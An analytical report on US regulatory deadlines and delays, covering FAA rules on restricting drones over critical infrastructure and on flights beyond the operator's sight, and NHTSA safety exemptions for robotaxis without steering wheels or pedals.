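Section 2209 of the 2016 law gave the Secretary of Transportation 180 days, until January 11, 2017, to set up a process for owners of fixed sites to ask the FAA to restrict drones nearby. The deadline was unrealistic because the FAA needed to issue a rule to create the process, and the step from proposed to final rule alone usually takes well over a year.

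In 2018 Congress added railway facilities to the list of eligible sites and set new deadlines, ordering a proposed rule by March 31, 2019, and a final rule 12 months after the proposal. The FAA published neither. It still had no proposal in 2024, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Process for Restricting Drone Flights Over Critical Infrastructure*, when Congress added state prisons and gave the agency another 90 days, until August 14, 2024. A June 2025 executive order also directed the FAA to finish the rule as soon as practicable.

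The FAA finally published the proposal, *Designation—Restrict the Operation of Unmanned Aircraft in Close Proximity* (2026), on May 6, 2026. Facilities in 16 sectors, including energy, chemicals and water, could apply for a restriction if they met size or risk criteria and showed that it was necessary. Applicants would have to describe the drone activity they had seen, explain what a drone could damage, and show that they had taken reasonable steps of their own, such as controlling access on the ground. A stricter restriction, lasting five years, would cover military and intelligence sites and others that the security agencies endorsed.

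Under an ordinary restriction, businesses flying under Part 107 or as air carriers could still cross the site if they broadcast their identity, notified the facility and took the shortest practicable time. The restriction would not give the owner any right to jam or shoot down a drone.

The law also requires the FAA to answer each application within 90 days, unless it sends the applicant a written reason for the delay. Under the proposal, the FAA would publish every request it found eligible and take comments on it for at least 30 days. Its cost estimate assumes that more than 9,000 sites would obtain restrictions. If so, the FAA would be running thousands of small rulemakings, and would probably send written reasons for delay routinely.

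The FAA (2026) extended the comment period on the proposal from July 6 to August 5, and had not issued a final rule by early December 2026. The 2024 law allows 16 months from the proposal, until September 6, 2027. But Congress also left the 2018 wording in place, which allows only 12 months, until May 6, 2027. A site owner who sued over the delay in the summer of 2027 would have to persuade a judge that the earlier deadline still applies.

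### Comparing the delays

| Duty | Purpose | Due | Done | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for paid deliveries (section 44808) | Permit | October 5, 2019 | Not final in December 2026 | Over 7 years |
| Rule or guidance on remote identification (section 2202) | Protect | July 15, 2018, if the report was on time | January 15, 2021 | 2½ years |
| Process for restricting airspace (section 2209, 2016 date) | Protect | January 11, 2017 | Not final in December 2026 | Almost 10 years |
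| Proposed rule under section 2209 (2018 date) | Protect | March 31, 2019 | May 6, 2026 | Just over 7 years |
| Proposed rule under section 2209 (2024 date) | Protect | August 14, 2024 | May 6, 2026 | Almost 21 months |

The last three rows concern one rule, so the table holds only three separate cases. The longest and shortest delays were both on protective deadlines, and the delay on the permissive deadline fell between them. On these figures, the FAA did not systematically favor permissive deadlines over protective ones. Including Part 107, which was 14 to 23 months late, would make the FAA's record on permissive deadlines look somewhat better, but that rule came from an earlier law and the FAA had begun work on it years before.

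Three cases can prove almost nothing about regulators in general. The less time Congress allowed, the later the rule was. The FAA had 180 days for the most overdue rule, a year for the next and two years for the least overdue. This is weak evidence that short deadlines backfire, because any particular ordering of three items occurs by chance one time in six. Which rules count as permissive and which as protective is also debatable. Remote identification protects people on the ground, but the industry needs it before regulators will allow more ambitious flights. If it counted as permissive, the record on protective rules would look much worse.

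The two kinds of date differed more clearly in the options people had while they waited. After a missed permissive date, a delivery firm could still use the slow air-carrier route, but the owner of a private refinery had no equivalent after a missed protective date. States could not step in, because only the FAA may regulate aviation safety and the use of the airspace. Federal security sites could still be protected through the special security instructions that the FAA already issues.

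### Possible causes

Lobbying explains these cases poorly, even though drone makers and delivery firms are better organised than people who live under flight paths. The industry wanted the delivery rule and still does not have it. Drone companies also had reason to want section 2209, because a single federal process would spare them differing local bans. *FAA Publishes Proposed Rule for Drone Restrictions Around Critical Infrastructure* (McNabb, 2026) links to earlier stories in which both the industry and amusement parks pressed the FAA to act. Lobbying may still have shaped the content of the rules. The FAA's docket records contacts with prison associations, information-technology groups and a data-centre company, but it does not establish who changed what.

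Missing technical standards explain the delay to remote identification much better than the delay to section 2209. Manufacturers could not comply with a remote identification rule until someone settled what a drone should transmit and how a receiver would read it, and Congress had told the FAA to work from industry's standards. Deliveries beyond the operator's sight similarly lacked standards for detecting other aircraft. But section 2209 called mainly for an application form, a set of criteria and a map, and it is the latest of the three. The section 2209 proposal relies on remote identification to decide which drones may cross a site, so the FAA had some reason to wait for that rule, but only until January 2021, more than five years before the proposal appeared.

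The need to agree with other agencies seems the most plausible cause of the delay to section 2209. The FAA had to work out, with the departments responsible for each of the 16 sectors, which facilities were vulnerable and what a drone could do to them. It also had to reconcile the restrictions with its duty to keep the airspace open, which it calls a "natural tension". Each new restriction closes airspace that the rest of its drone programme is meant to open, so the agency had little reason of its own to hurry. These reasons don't explain why the work took nearly ten years, and neither does the FAA's proposal.

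Litigation had a smaller effect. The registration case removed an identification measure for less than seven months. The main challenge to remote identification, *Brennan v. Dickson*, came after the FAA had published the rule, so the lawsuit cannot have caused the delay in writing it. The D.C. Circuit rejected the challenge in 2022.

### Identification after admission

Part 107 let businesses fly small drones from August 2016, and hobbyists were already flying them, but the FAA did not enforce remote identification until March 2024. For most of that time, a police officer who saw a drone over a prison had no reliable way to learn whose it was. Registration helped only if someone recovered the drone and read the number on it.

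The delay also raised the cost of the fix. More than a million drones were on the FAA's register by December 2024, according to Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026). A maker can build a transmitter into a new model fairly cheaply, but the owner of an older drone has to buy an add-on module or fly only at approved sites, and may do neither. Legislators who set a date for admitting a machine before a date for identifying it leave the harder job until there are more machines and more owners to object.

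If lawful drones identify themselves, the police can concentrate on the ones that do not. The FAA makes the same argument for restricting airspace under section 2209. Identification would not have stopped a determined attacker, however. In July 2020, officials recovered a drone trailing a thick copper wire near an electrical substation in Pennsylvania, apparently meant to cause a short circuit, and its operator was very unlikely to have left a transmitter on.

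It was arguably reasonable for the FAA to issue Part 107 before requiring remote identification. Waiting would have left bridge inspectors and photographers unable to fly their drones, or waiting for exemptions, for another four and a half years. Their drones also had to stay in sight, so the operator was usually close enough for an officer to find. That argument is weaker for drones flown out of sight, whose operators may be miles away. Delivery companies are a partial exception, since the FAA knew who they were from their certificates.

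The FAA applied this reasoning to flights over people. In its 2019 proposal to allow them, it said it planned to finish the remote identification rule first, and it published both final rules on January 15, 2021. Linking the two rules gave drone companies a reason to want the identification rule finished. Congress could have written a similar link into section 44808, but the section's list of what the rule must contain does not mention identification.

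The same problem is about to recur with section 2209. If, in the next few months, the White House clears the final rule for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight, those flights will be able to start before a refinery or a state prison can apply to restrict the airspace above it.

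## The 2024 US law on drones flown beyond the operator's sight

Section 930 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024, now section 44811 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, requires the FAA to issue a rule on drones flown beyond the operator's sight. The FAA proposed the rule almost 11 months after the section's deadline. The final rule is due on Monday, December 7, and Ryan reported on December 3 that it was still at OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations.

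### What Congress asked for

Section 930 told the FAA to propose a "performance-based regulatory pathway" for flying drones out of sight, meaning rules that set the result an operator must achieve but not the method. Under the U.S. Code, the FAA may let a manufacturer declare that its drone meets a standard the agency has accepted, but may not require type certification, the long design review that crewed aircraft go through. It must write operating rules and, if appropriate, protocols for sharing data such as drones' positions over a network. It must also address the safety of crewed aircraft, including balloons, which can't steer to avoid drones and often have no electrical system to power a transmitter.

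Congress attached these requirements to the proposed rule. The final rule only has to be "based on" the proposal, so the FAA has some room to change provisions after reading the comments. Congress did not specify who should give way when a drone and a crewed aircraft meet, which turned out to be the hardest question.

The four-month deadline for a proposal was more realistic than it seems because the FAA had begun the work in June 2021, when it set up its advisory committee. By the time the Act passed, the agency had had the committee's report for more than two years, and section 930 let it continue that work without changing its scope.

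### Two sets of dates

President Trump signed Executive Order 14307, *Unleashing American Drone Dominance* (2025), on June 6, 2025, when the proposed rule was almost nine months late. The order gave the FAA 30 days to issue the proposal and 240 days, "as appropriate", to publish the final rule. It has less legal force than section 930, but it called for the final rule ten months earlier than the statute turned out to require.

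| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 16, 2024 | The Act becomes law |
| September 16, 2024 | Statutory deadline for the proposal; the FAA misses it |
| July 6, 2025 | The order's deadline for the proposal; the FAA misses it by a month |
| August 7, 2025 | The FAA publishes the proposal |
| October 6, 2025 | Comments close |
| January 28, 2026 | The FAA reopens comments for 14 days on one disputed subject |
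| February 1, 2026 | The order's deadline for the final rule; the FAA misses it |
| July 10, 2026 | The FAA sends the draft final rule to OIRA |
| December 7, 2026 | Statutory deadline for the final rule |

Trade coverage has often confused the two sets of dates. Commercial UAV News, for example, treated the missed winter date as the statutory deadline, which made the FAA look ten months later than it was.

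OIRA's usual 90-day review period ended on October 8, and the usual extension would have ended on November 7. The draft is not public, so nobody outside the government can yet say what the FAA has changed since the proposal, as Harrison (2026) pointed out in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, written for the helicopter trade group Vertical Aviation International (VAI). OIRA may clear the draft as it stands, ask for edits or send it back.

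### How the proposed Part 108 would work

At present, drones can fly beyond their operators' sight only under a waiver or an exemption. The FAA had approved more than 1,000 such waivers by December 2025, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Transforming Aviation* (2026). The largest covers 377 square miles and belongs to the Choctaw Nation of Oklahoma, according to the news site DroneXL. Section 908 of the 2024 Act told the FAA to judge waiver requests by performance and risk. The executive order then gave the agency 120 days to begin using AI tools to find similar past cases and recommend consistent conditions. Those measures could speed up approvals, but every operator would still have to apply.

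The proposal would add Part 108 to the aviation regulations. The FAA would approve a company, its flying area and its aircraft, and the company could then fly routinely within those approvals.

| What needs approval | Who approves it | What the applicant must show |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | FAA, by permit or certificate | Depends on the size and risk of the operation |
| The flying area | FAA | Boundaries, rough number of daily flights, take-off and landing sites, radio coverage |
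| The aircraft | FAA, by accepting the manufacturer's declaration | Tests against an industry standard |
| The traffic data service | FAA, under a new Part 146 | Conformity with industry standards, after vetting and testing |
| Supervisors, flight coordinators and some other staff | Transportation Security Administration (TSA) | A background check, which may include fingerprints |
| A delivery company's security programme | TSA | Measures that limit security risks |

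The operating permit, the lighter of the two forms of permission, would cover lower-risk work, with limits on the drones' weight, the size of the fleet and the population below. The FAA expects to issue permits promptly. They would last 24 months, according to the News/Media Alliance's *FAA Releases Drone Rulemaking*. A company that wanted heavier drones, a larger fleet or flights over more crowded areas would need an operating certificate, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025). Certificates would not expire, but the FAA would inspect their holders more often. Holders would also need a training programme and a safety management system, a formal process for finding and dealing with hazards.

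Under Part 107, the FAA tests the individual who flies the drone. Under Part 108, it would require certificate holders to appoint an operations supervisor, who is responsible for safety and security, and flight coordinators, who oversee the drones and step in if something goes wrong. Neither would need any pilot's licence. This makes sense if software does the flying and one person watches many drones. It also means the FAA would depend heavily on each company's own training.

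Part 108 would approve drones by a shorter route than type certification. An industry body would write a technical standard, and the FAA would decide whether to accept it. The manufacturer would then test its drone against the standard and file a declaration of compliance. If satisfied, the FAA would grant an approval that Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* calls an "airworthiness acceptance". The drone could weigh up to 1,320 pounds with its load, which is 24 times the Part 107 limit and about the weight of a small two-seat aeroplane. Part 107 relied on the lightness of small drones to protect people underneath. Part 108 would instead sort flights into five categories by population density, with tighter conditions as density rises, and ban flights over large open-air gatherings.

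After the rule was published, the FAA would still have to accept standards and approve data services before deliveries could start, and delivery companies would need a security programme from the TSA. In September, *TSA Plans Closed-Door BVLOS Security Sessions* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the TSA was still arranging for industry to help it draft model programmes.

### A light aircraft meets a delivery drone

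An example illustrates the dispute over right of way. A two-seat aeroplane from the 1940s with no electrical system is flying at 300 feet over sparsely populated farmland, well away from any airport. It does not carry ADS-B Out, the equipment that broadcasts an aircraft's position, height and speed at least once a second, and is not required to at that height over open country. A delivery drone is coming towards it at the same height.

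Under Part 107 a drone must give way to every other aircraft. Under the proposal, the drone would have the right of way except in four cases, which the FAA summarised in January 2026. It would have to yield to a crewed aircraft that is broadcasting its position, to one taking off or landing at an airport or heliport, to any in Class B or C airspace (the controlled zones around busy airports), and to any over the most densely populated areas, known as Category 5. The aeroplane over the farm is not broadcasting and none of the other exceptions applies, so its pilot would have to give way.

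To do that, the pilot must first see the drone. It would not transmit on ADS-B, according to an Experimental Aircraft Association analysis reported by General Aviation News (2025). It would have lights and broadcast a remote identification signal, but regulators designed that signal for the police, and GAO cites a study in which some transmitters that met the FAA's standard had only a fraction of the range of others. The pilot therefore has to rely on eyesight. If the aeroplane flies at 90 miles per hour and the drone at 60, they approach each other head-on at 220 feet per second, so a pilot who spots the drone a quarter of a mile away has six seconds to recognise it, decide and turn.

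The proposal would require drones to carry equipment that can detect aircraft that are not broadcasting their position only in Class B and C airspace and over Category 5 areas, so a drone over the farm may not detect the plane. The traffic data service would not help either, because it keeps drones apart from other drones and the Experimental Aircraft Association found it incompatible with air traffic control's systems. Avoiding a collision over the farm could therefore depend entirely on the pilot.

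The drone would instead have to yield if the pilot carried an approved portable beacon, which would give it a signal to react to. It would also have to yield if the pilot were landing at a grass airstrip, although it might have no equipment that could detect the aeroplane. In that case safety would depend mainly on a separate rule against interfering with traffic at airports.

The FAA intended the beacon as a low-cost option for pilots like this one, but nobody was selling a suitable device. The agency had already written performance standards for a simple beacon, but no manufacturer had produced one, partly because of development costs. When the Department of Transportation tested portable ADS-B devices in 2024, it found that the device's position, its orientation and the aircraft's structure all weaken the signal, and that these losses multiply. The FAA had considered requiring ADS-B Out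 on crewed aircraft below 500 feet but rejected the idea as too costly for pilots.

The priority for drones came from the 2022 committee, which wanted unequipped crewed aircraft to yield to them. FAA officials told GAO that the committee had not accounted for low-flying aircraft without the equipment, or for police and military aircraft that are allowed to switch it off. The proposal adds four exceptions around airports and cities, but none covers a police helicopter flying over open country with the equipment switched off.

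### Refusing more time, then reopening the comments

The FAA received two requests to lengthen the 60-day comment period. One person asked for ten more days, or 20 days for people to reply to each other's comments. The company Sky Sail Balloons asked for more time and suggested that the FAA divide the rule by area of concern. The FAA refused both requests in a notice published on September 29, 2025. It said that meeting the executive order's 240-day limit would take "extraordinary measures", so extending the period or splitting the rule was impracticable.

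The FAA based this refusal on the order, not on the statutory deadline, which was then more than 14 months away. Ten extra days would not have affected the statutory timetable. Refusing a balloon company was also awkward, because Congress had told the FAA to consider balloons in particular.

The FAA received about 3,100 comments, and more than half discussed the right of way. Many commenters thought the rule would confuse pilots because priority would change from place to place, and others raised practical objections to making crewed aircraft yield at all. Critics on the opposite side thought the equipment for detecting aircraft that do not broadcast their position was too expensive and unproven. After two listening sessions with drone manufacturers and industry associations on January 6, 2026, the FAA reopened the comment period on January 28 for 14 days.

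The FAA asked seven groups of questions, nearly all about beacons, including whether suitable devices existed, how soon they could reach the market, whether they could keep a pilot anonymous, and whether they could warn a pilot when they failed. An agency would usually want to know these things before proposing a rule that depends on them. The reopened period ran to February 11, so by reopening it the FAA in effect gave up the order's date of February 1.

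Autonomy Global's *FAA Reopens BVLOS Comment Period, Raising Fresh Questions About Process* contrasted the reopening with the FAA's earlier refusal to extend the first comment period. AVweb's *FAA Declines Extension for Part 108 Comment Period* reported that the FAA then refused to extend the second period too, arguing that the public had already discussed these subjects and that more delay could hurt companies planning flights.

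### Haste or the dispute

DroneXL blames the right-of-way dispute for the missed date in February 2026 and argues that the order treated a problem of physics and equipment as paperwork. That is partly right, but the order's deadline could hardly have been met even without the dispute. The FAA published its proposal 178 days before February 1. The comment period took 60 of those days, and OIRA's normal review can take 90. That would leave 28 days to read 3,100 comments, answer them and rewrite a 647-page proposal.

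The FAA worked quickly after August 2025 compared with the 500 to 600 days that Atherley found usual. It sent its draft final rule to OIRA 337 days after the proposal, despite the second comment period and a 43-day government shutdown that autumn. The dispute probably delayed the draft by some weeks or months, but it's hard to be more exact because the FAA was working on the rest of the rule at the same time.

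The proposal came out almost 11 months late, which the dispute over it cannot explain but the underlying problem might. The FAA was still testing portable beacons in May and June of 2024, during the four months that Congress had given it to write the proposal. The detection technology that the Inspector General had found missing in 2014 now existed in several forms, but the FAA had not decided whether drone companies or pilots should pay for it.

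The rush also did some harm, mainly because it kept everything in one package. If the FAA had split the rule, as Sky Sail Balloons suggested, it might have finished the permits and the aircraft standards while the argument about priority continued. It would have needed an interim rule for encounters, though, and the obvious one, that drones keep yielding to everybody, would have done little for companies that cannot detect silent aircraft. In a September 2025 letter, a pilots' coalition suggested a milder step, a supplementary proposal that would take account of the comments (AOPA, 2025). The FAA's narrow reopening in January was a smaller version of the same idea.

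### The audit of collision-avoidance planning

Congress had ordered GAO to review the technology for detecting and avoiding aircraft at low altitude. GAO reported in February 2026 that most waivers for flights out of sight relied on receiving ADS-B signals. This works well when the other aircraft is transmitting, and drone companies told the auditors that they could pick one up miles away. But hills block the signal, and it depends on GPS, which an attacker can jam or imitate. The Department of Transportation proposed in August 2025 to let drones rely on ADS-B over most of the country, but its officials said in December 2025 that ADS-B alone is not a reliable way for drones to detect and avoid other aircraft.

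The alternatives all have drawbacks. Cameras can mistake birds for aircraft and work less well in cloud, and microphones pick up wind and traffic. Ground radar works day and night but has a short range and is hard to move, which ties an operator to one area. The FAA had still approved each of the three for at least one operator. One company's drones combine ADS-B reception with microphones and automatically turn away from an approaching aircraft.

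GAO's main criticism was of the FAA's longer-term planning. The FAA wants an airspace in which every aircraft shares its position electronically, with the first parts working by about 2035. Large numbers of drones could overload the frequencies ADS-B uses, so the plan needs a new technology for two-way communication. The FAA's roadmap shows work on detection and avoidance running to 2030, but it lists only four milestones, all in 2025 and 2026. The FAA also had not worked out who would develop the technology or by when. GAO recommended that the FAA settle the roles, costs and technical milestones, and the department agreed.

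FAA officials told GAO that they had few resources and had used them on the Part 108 rule and on approving waivers. Work on the rule that would allow many more drones to fly displaced planning for the system that would let drones and other aircraft locate each other, which is the kind of problem critics of statutory deadlines warn about. Congress set a date of May 2027 for the wider plan, which is after the deadline for admitting the drones.

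The report is limited evidence of what pilots and companies want. GAO interviewed about two dozen organisations, chosen for their involvement, and warned that their views do not represent the whole industry.

### Who should give way

Drone companies agree that the present system must be replaced. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, by the industry's trade group, the Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International, describes it as a patchwork that allows new uses but keeps them small. The companies disagree about sensors. Ambrose reports in *Rulemaking Watch* that Amazon Prime Air wants every Part 108 drone to be able to detect and avoid other aircraft, while Wing opposes a mandate. Opponents argue that sensors add weight, and a heavier drone does more damage if it hits something. That argument is fair for a drone of a few pounds but weak for one of 1,320 pounds, and the proposal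 would allow both.

AOPA, the private pilots' association, wants the duty to be mutual. By its own account (AOPA, 2025), it argued in formal comments that priority should depend on which aircraft can manoeuvre better, and that drones should not have blanket priority over aircraft that don't broadcast. It also complained that the leaders of the 2022 committee all came from the drone community and dismissed crewed aviation's objections.

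Some commenters reply that the cheapest solution is for everyone at low altitude to transmit, since one signal can warn every drone nearby. Pilots object that gliders and some older aircraft have no electrical system to power a transmitter. Some also fear that the authorities would use the broadcasts to enforce noise rules, which is a reason to protect their data but a weak reason not to transmit. The pilots' case is strong while no suitable beacon is on sale. If someone produces a cheap one that works, it will be harder to argue that thousands of drones should carry sensors so that a few pilots don't have to carry a beacon.

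Agricultural and helicopter pilots have a more specific complaint because they work at low altitude. The FAA reasoned in the proposal that crewed aircraft cannot safely fly within 400 feet of a structure, so drones could use that space. Helicopter operators dispute this in VAI's *Part 108* and want drones, as the more manoeuvrable aircraft, to always yield. According to AOPA's *Aviators seek revisions to proposed drone rule*, crewed aircraft routinely fly within 50 feet of structures, for example when helicopters work on power lines.

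The dispute matters most in what the proposal calls shielded areas, where the FAA does not expect crewed aircraft. A summary by the National Agricultural Aviation Association (NAAA) indicates that drones in those areas would not have to yield even to an aircraft that is broadcasting its position. A power-line helicopter operator could pay for the broadcasting equipment and still not have the right of way. The FAA could fix this without changing the rest of the rule by defining the areas more narrowly or by requiring drones there to yield to any aircraft that is broadcasting.

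A crop-dusting pilot flying a few feet above a field has little attention to spare for spotting drones, and many crop dusters are not required to carry ADS-B Out. Farm pilots have already won a requirement that drones carry anti-collision lights, which they had sought for 12 years. They also have a commercial interest, because the proposal would admit large spraying drones that compete with them, but that does not make them wrong about the risk.

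Airline pilots' associations also pushed back hard, according to DroneXL. Airline pilots have less at stake in the right-of-way rule itself, because airliners broadcast their position and fly low mainly near airports, where drones would have to yield. Airline passengers would be exposed mainly to failures, such as a drone that strays or a jammed GPS signal. A second kind of sensor on the drone would help with some of these failures, as FAA officials acknowledged to GAO.

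The proposed rule would hurt some drone operators. It would end Part 107 waivers for flights out of sight, and the training company Pilot Institute warned that this could ground firms that have flown safely for years but cannot afford highly automated drones. DJI, the Chinese drone manufacturer, objected that the draft would shut out foreign-made aircraft and pilots who fly by hand. News organisations feared that the limits on aerial surveying, the category that covers their work, would keep their drones out of dense city areas. A coalition of operators has asked the FAA for a separate low-risk regulatory pathway for manually flown drones, modelled on how the FAA made night flights and flights over people routine.

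## US safety exemptions for cars without manual controls

Businesses that wanted to fly drones had to wait for new rules, whereas companies that build cars without a steering wheel or pedals face existing US rules, some of which require those parts. A company can ask the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle design, for an exemption. No law sets a deadline for NHTSA's answer. General Motors twice waited more than two and a half years and withdrew its request each time, while Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, got an answer in 11 months.

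### Why a missing pedal matters

Carmakers do not need approval before they sell a new model in the US. Each maker certifies that its vehicles meet all applicable Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and NHTSA checks afterwards by inspecting vehicles or opening an investigation. A company can therefore put an automated driving system (hardware and software that perform the whole driving task) into an ordinary car without NHTSA's approval, as long as the car keeps its steering wheel, pedals and mirrors. Waymo, which dominates the US robotaxi market according to Transport Topics' *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*, runs its current fleet without a federal exemption.

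Zoox's robotaxi has no brake pedal because no human will drive it, but the brake standard requires one. The company asked to be exempted from parts of eight standards, covering windscreen defrosting, wipers, lamps, rear visibility, brakes, interior impacts, glazing and crash protection. Some of the conflicts are minor. The one over crash protection is about where the airbag warning label goes, according to Motor1's *Zoox Can Start Charging For Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis In Las Vegas*.

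### How an exemption works

NHTSA grants exemptions under section 30113 of title 49 of the U.S. Code and its own regulations, known as Part 555. An applicant must show one of four things: that complying would cause it serious financial hardship, that the exemption would help it develop a new safety feature, that the exemption would help it develop a low-emission vehicle, or that complying would stop it from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard. Zoox relied on the last of these grounds. NHTSA must also find that the exemption serves the public interest and the aims of the vehicle safety law.

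An exemption on the equal-safety ground covers at most 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months and lasts at most two years, although the maker can apply to renew it. NHTSA may attach any terms it considers appropriate. These can apply for the vehicles' whole useful life, as the agency explained in its request for comments on Zoox's petition, *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (Federal Register, 2026).

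The agency reads the application, asks questions, publishes a notice, takes public comments and then publishes its decision with reasons. The law sets no time limit for these steps, so a petitioner whose application stalls would have to sue over unreasonable delay without a statutory deadline to cite.

The equal-safety test barely covers how well a person or software drives, because federal standards regulate vehicles and the states license drivers. A robotaxi could match an ordinary car on brakes, glass and airbags and still turn left into oncoming traffic. NHTSA has to address driving ability through the public-interest finding and the terms it attaches to an exemption.

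### Four petitions

| Applicant | Vehicle | Filed | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM | Chevrolet Bolt without manual controls | January 2018 | Withdrawn, October 2020 | About 33 months |
| Nuro | Small delivery vehicle with nobody on board | October 2018 | Granted, February 2020 | Over 15 months |
| GM | Origin, a purpose-built shuttle | February 2022 | Withdrawn, October 2024 | About 32 months |
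| Zoox | Purpose-built robotaxi | August 22, 2025 | Granted, July 31, 2026 | Just over 11 months |

Ford also filed a petition, and EVMagz reports that both Ford and GM withdrew after long delays.

Nuro's petition was the easiest to decide because its vehicle carried groceries rather than people, drove at no more than 25 miles per hour, and needed exemptions only from the requirements for mirrors, a windscreen and a rear-view camera.

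GM had other reasons to withdraw besides the wait. It withdrew the first petition when Cruise, its self-driving subsidiary, moved from the Bolt to the Origin. In October 2023 a Cruise Bolt with ordinary controls hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise stopped its driverless service, and GM dropped the Origin the following year, while the second petition was still pending. However, NHTSA had already held that petition for about 20 months without deciding it when the accident happened.

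### What NHTSA decided about Zoox

In 2022 Zoox certified that its robotaxi already met the standards, without first petitioning for an exemption. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether it did, inspected two of the vehicles, and in December 2024 sent the company a report listing several apparent violations. In a letter to the agency, Zoox still defended its certification as a "reasonable and logical reading" of the standards, but acknowledged that NHTSA considered hand and foot controls, wipers and mirrors compulsory even in a car that only software will drive.

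In June 2025 Zoox applied for permission to demonstrate its vehicles under another provision, section 30114, and NHTSA granted it on August 4. The permission covered only listed vehicles, and Zoox could not sell them or charge for rides. The agency also made Zoox cover or remove every statement that the vehicles complied with the standards. On August 22 the company applied for the commercial exemption.

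NHTSA took 343 days to decide that application. On September 25, 2025, it acknowledged the petition and wrote that it would ask for comments once it had enough information (NHTSA, 2025). The agency and the company then spent 167 days, almost half the total, on questions and answers. The comment period lasted 30 days, and the agency took another 112 to reach its decision.

NHTSA received about 120 comments on Zoox's petition. Mothers Against Drunk Driving and several groups for blind and disabled people supported it, while labour unions and some individuals criticised it, according to a mid-year survey of vehicle regulation by the law firm Covington (2026). Zoox submitted nine appendices, and the public file includes a rescue sheet and an emergency response guide for firefighters. The company also asked for confidential treatment of parts of its evidence, so the public saw only redacted versions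 of the application, the appendices and its answers to NHTSA's questions, and outside engineers could not fully check its argument.

In its *Notice of grant of application for temporary exemption*, NHTSA accepted Zoox's claim of equal overall safety and exempted it from parts of all eight standards. The exemption runs from July 31, 2026 to July 31, 2028, according to the grant's Federal Register entry. NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison told Carrier Management (2026) that the car's systems "exceed the equivalent performance requirements of a compliant vehicle", but that NHTSA still wanted to make sure the driving software would "operate appropriately". The equal-safety finding rests mainly on the hardware, and NHTSA left much of the question of how well the car drives to the exemption's conditions.

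Those conditions are stricter than anything an ordinary carmaker faces:

- Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops on the road.
- Its remote operators must all be in the United States.
- It may not sell the vehicles to the public.
- NHTSA will issue Operational Authorizations, which it can widen as the driving system matures.
- NHTSA can withdraw the exemption if it sees major safety problems.

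The authorisations are the most useful of these because they let NHTSA start small and expand permission as evidence arrives. They also leave much of the decision's substance to letters that the agency will write later. It has promised to publish the letters but has not promised to take comments on them.

Zoox was already giving free rides in Las Vegas, San Francisco, Austin and Miami, so the main immediate change was that it could charge for them. It had already recalled 270 vehicles in May 2025, after an empty robotaxi and a passenger car crashed in Las Vegas, and had later recalled software over how the cars handled heavy smoke. Recalls show that a company is fixing faults, but not whether its cars crash more or less often than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, told PBS that most companies do not report how many miles their automated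 vehicles drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the federal data. The same gap in the data made the early drone record hard to judge.

### Testing without a petition: the FAST Act

The Fixing America's Surface Transportation (FAST) Act of December 2015 lets some manufacturers use vehicles that don't meet the safety standards on public roads without petitioning for an exemption. They may do so only for testing or evaluation, and must agree not to sell the vehicles afterwards. They must also have made and distributed certified vehicles in the US before the Act became law, and have filed basic identification papers with the government.

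The statute itself grants this permission, so NHTSA has no decision to delay. The permission has no cap on vehicle numbers, no expiry date and no requirement to show equal safety. GM could test as many Origins as it liked while its petition was pending at NHTSA. Zoox had never sold a car, so it had to use the demonstration programme to do much the same thing.

Eligibility depends on whether a company was selling cars in 2015, which is hard to defend. A long record of building ordinary cars is some evidence that a firm can make sound brakes and manage a recall, but it is poor evidence that its software can drive. The exception at least bars companies from selling the cars, and a company cannot build a business on testing alone. It is a reasonable way to allow experiments quickly, but Congress did not require companies to report the results to anyone.

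### The 2017 bills

GM filed its first petition while Congress was trying to loosen the exemption law. The SELF DRIVE Act, which the House passed in September 2017, would have raised the cap on exempt vehicles from 2,500 a year to 25,000 in the first year and 100,000 by the third. It would also have given NHTSA two years to issue a rule requiring companies to submit safety assessments. The Senate's AV START Act, which a committee approved that October, would have raised the cap in steps from 15,000 to 80,000. Several Democratic senators held up the Senate bill over safety and clauses that would force injured passengers into private arbitration. Both bills died when that Congress ended, and the cap is still 2,500.

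### What the 2026 bills said, version by version

Members of the House tried again on February 5, 2026, with two bills. The *Motor Vehicle Modernization Act of 2026* (H.R. 7389) covered exemptions among many other subjects, while the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (H.R. 7390) covered standards for automated driving. Press and law-firm summaries tend to confuse the two bills, and H.R. 7389 has changed since its introduction.

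| Text | Yearly cap | Longest exemption | Decision limit | Other dated duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current law (equal-safety ground) | 2,500 | 2 years | None | None |
| H.R. 7389 as introduced, February 5 | 90,000 | 5 years | 1 year, then deemed approval | Guidance on proving equal safety within 1 year |
| H.R. 7389 as a subcommittee forwarded it, February 10 | 90,000 | 5 years | 1 year, then deemed approval | The same guidance |
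| Substitute for H.R. 7389, May 19 | No exemption section | No exemption section | No exemption section | None on exemptions or safety cases |
| H.R. 7390 as introduced, February 5 | No change | No change | None | Safety-case rule by September 30, 2027 |

The House Energy and Commerce Committee's print shows that the subcommittee left the exemption section unchanged. Three months later, the section was missing from the contents list of the committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7389* (2026). Covington's survey, written after June 26, still listed a one-year limit as part of the bill, but only the earlier versions contained it. The substitute would still require NHTSA to publish a plan every two years listing its rules, their statutory deadlines and the causes of any delay. If the plan were late, the agency would have 30 days to explain why to Congress. These requirements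 would make delays easier to see but would not give petitioners an answer.

### How the one-year limit would have worked

Under the February text, NHTSA would have had a year to decide on a complete application. If the agency missed that deadline, the application would have counted as approved, unless the agency had told the applicant in writing during that year how the application was incomplete.

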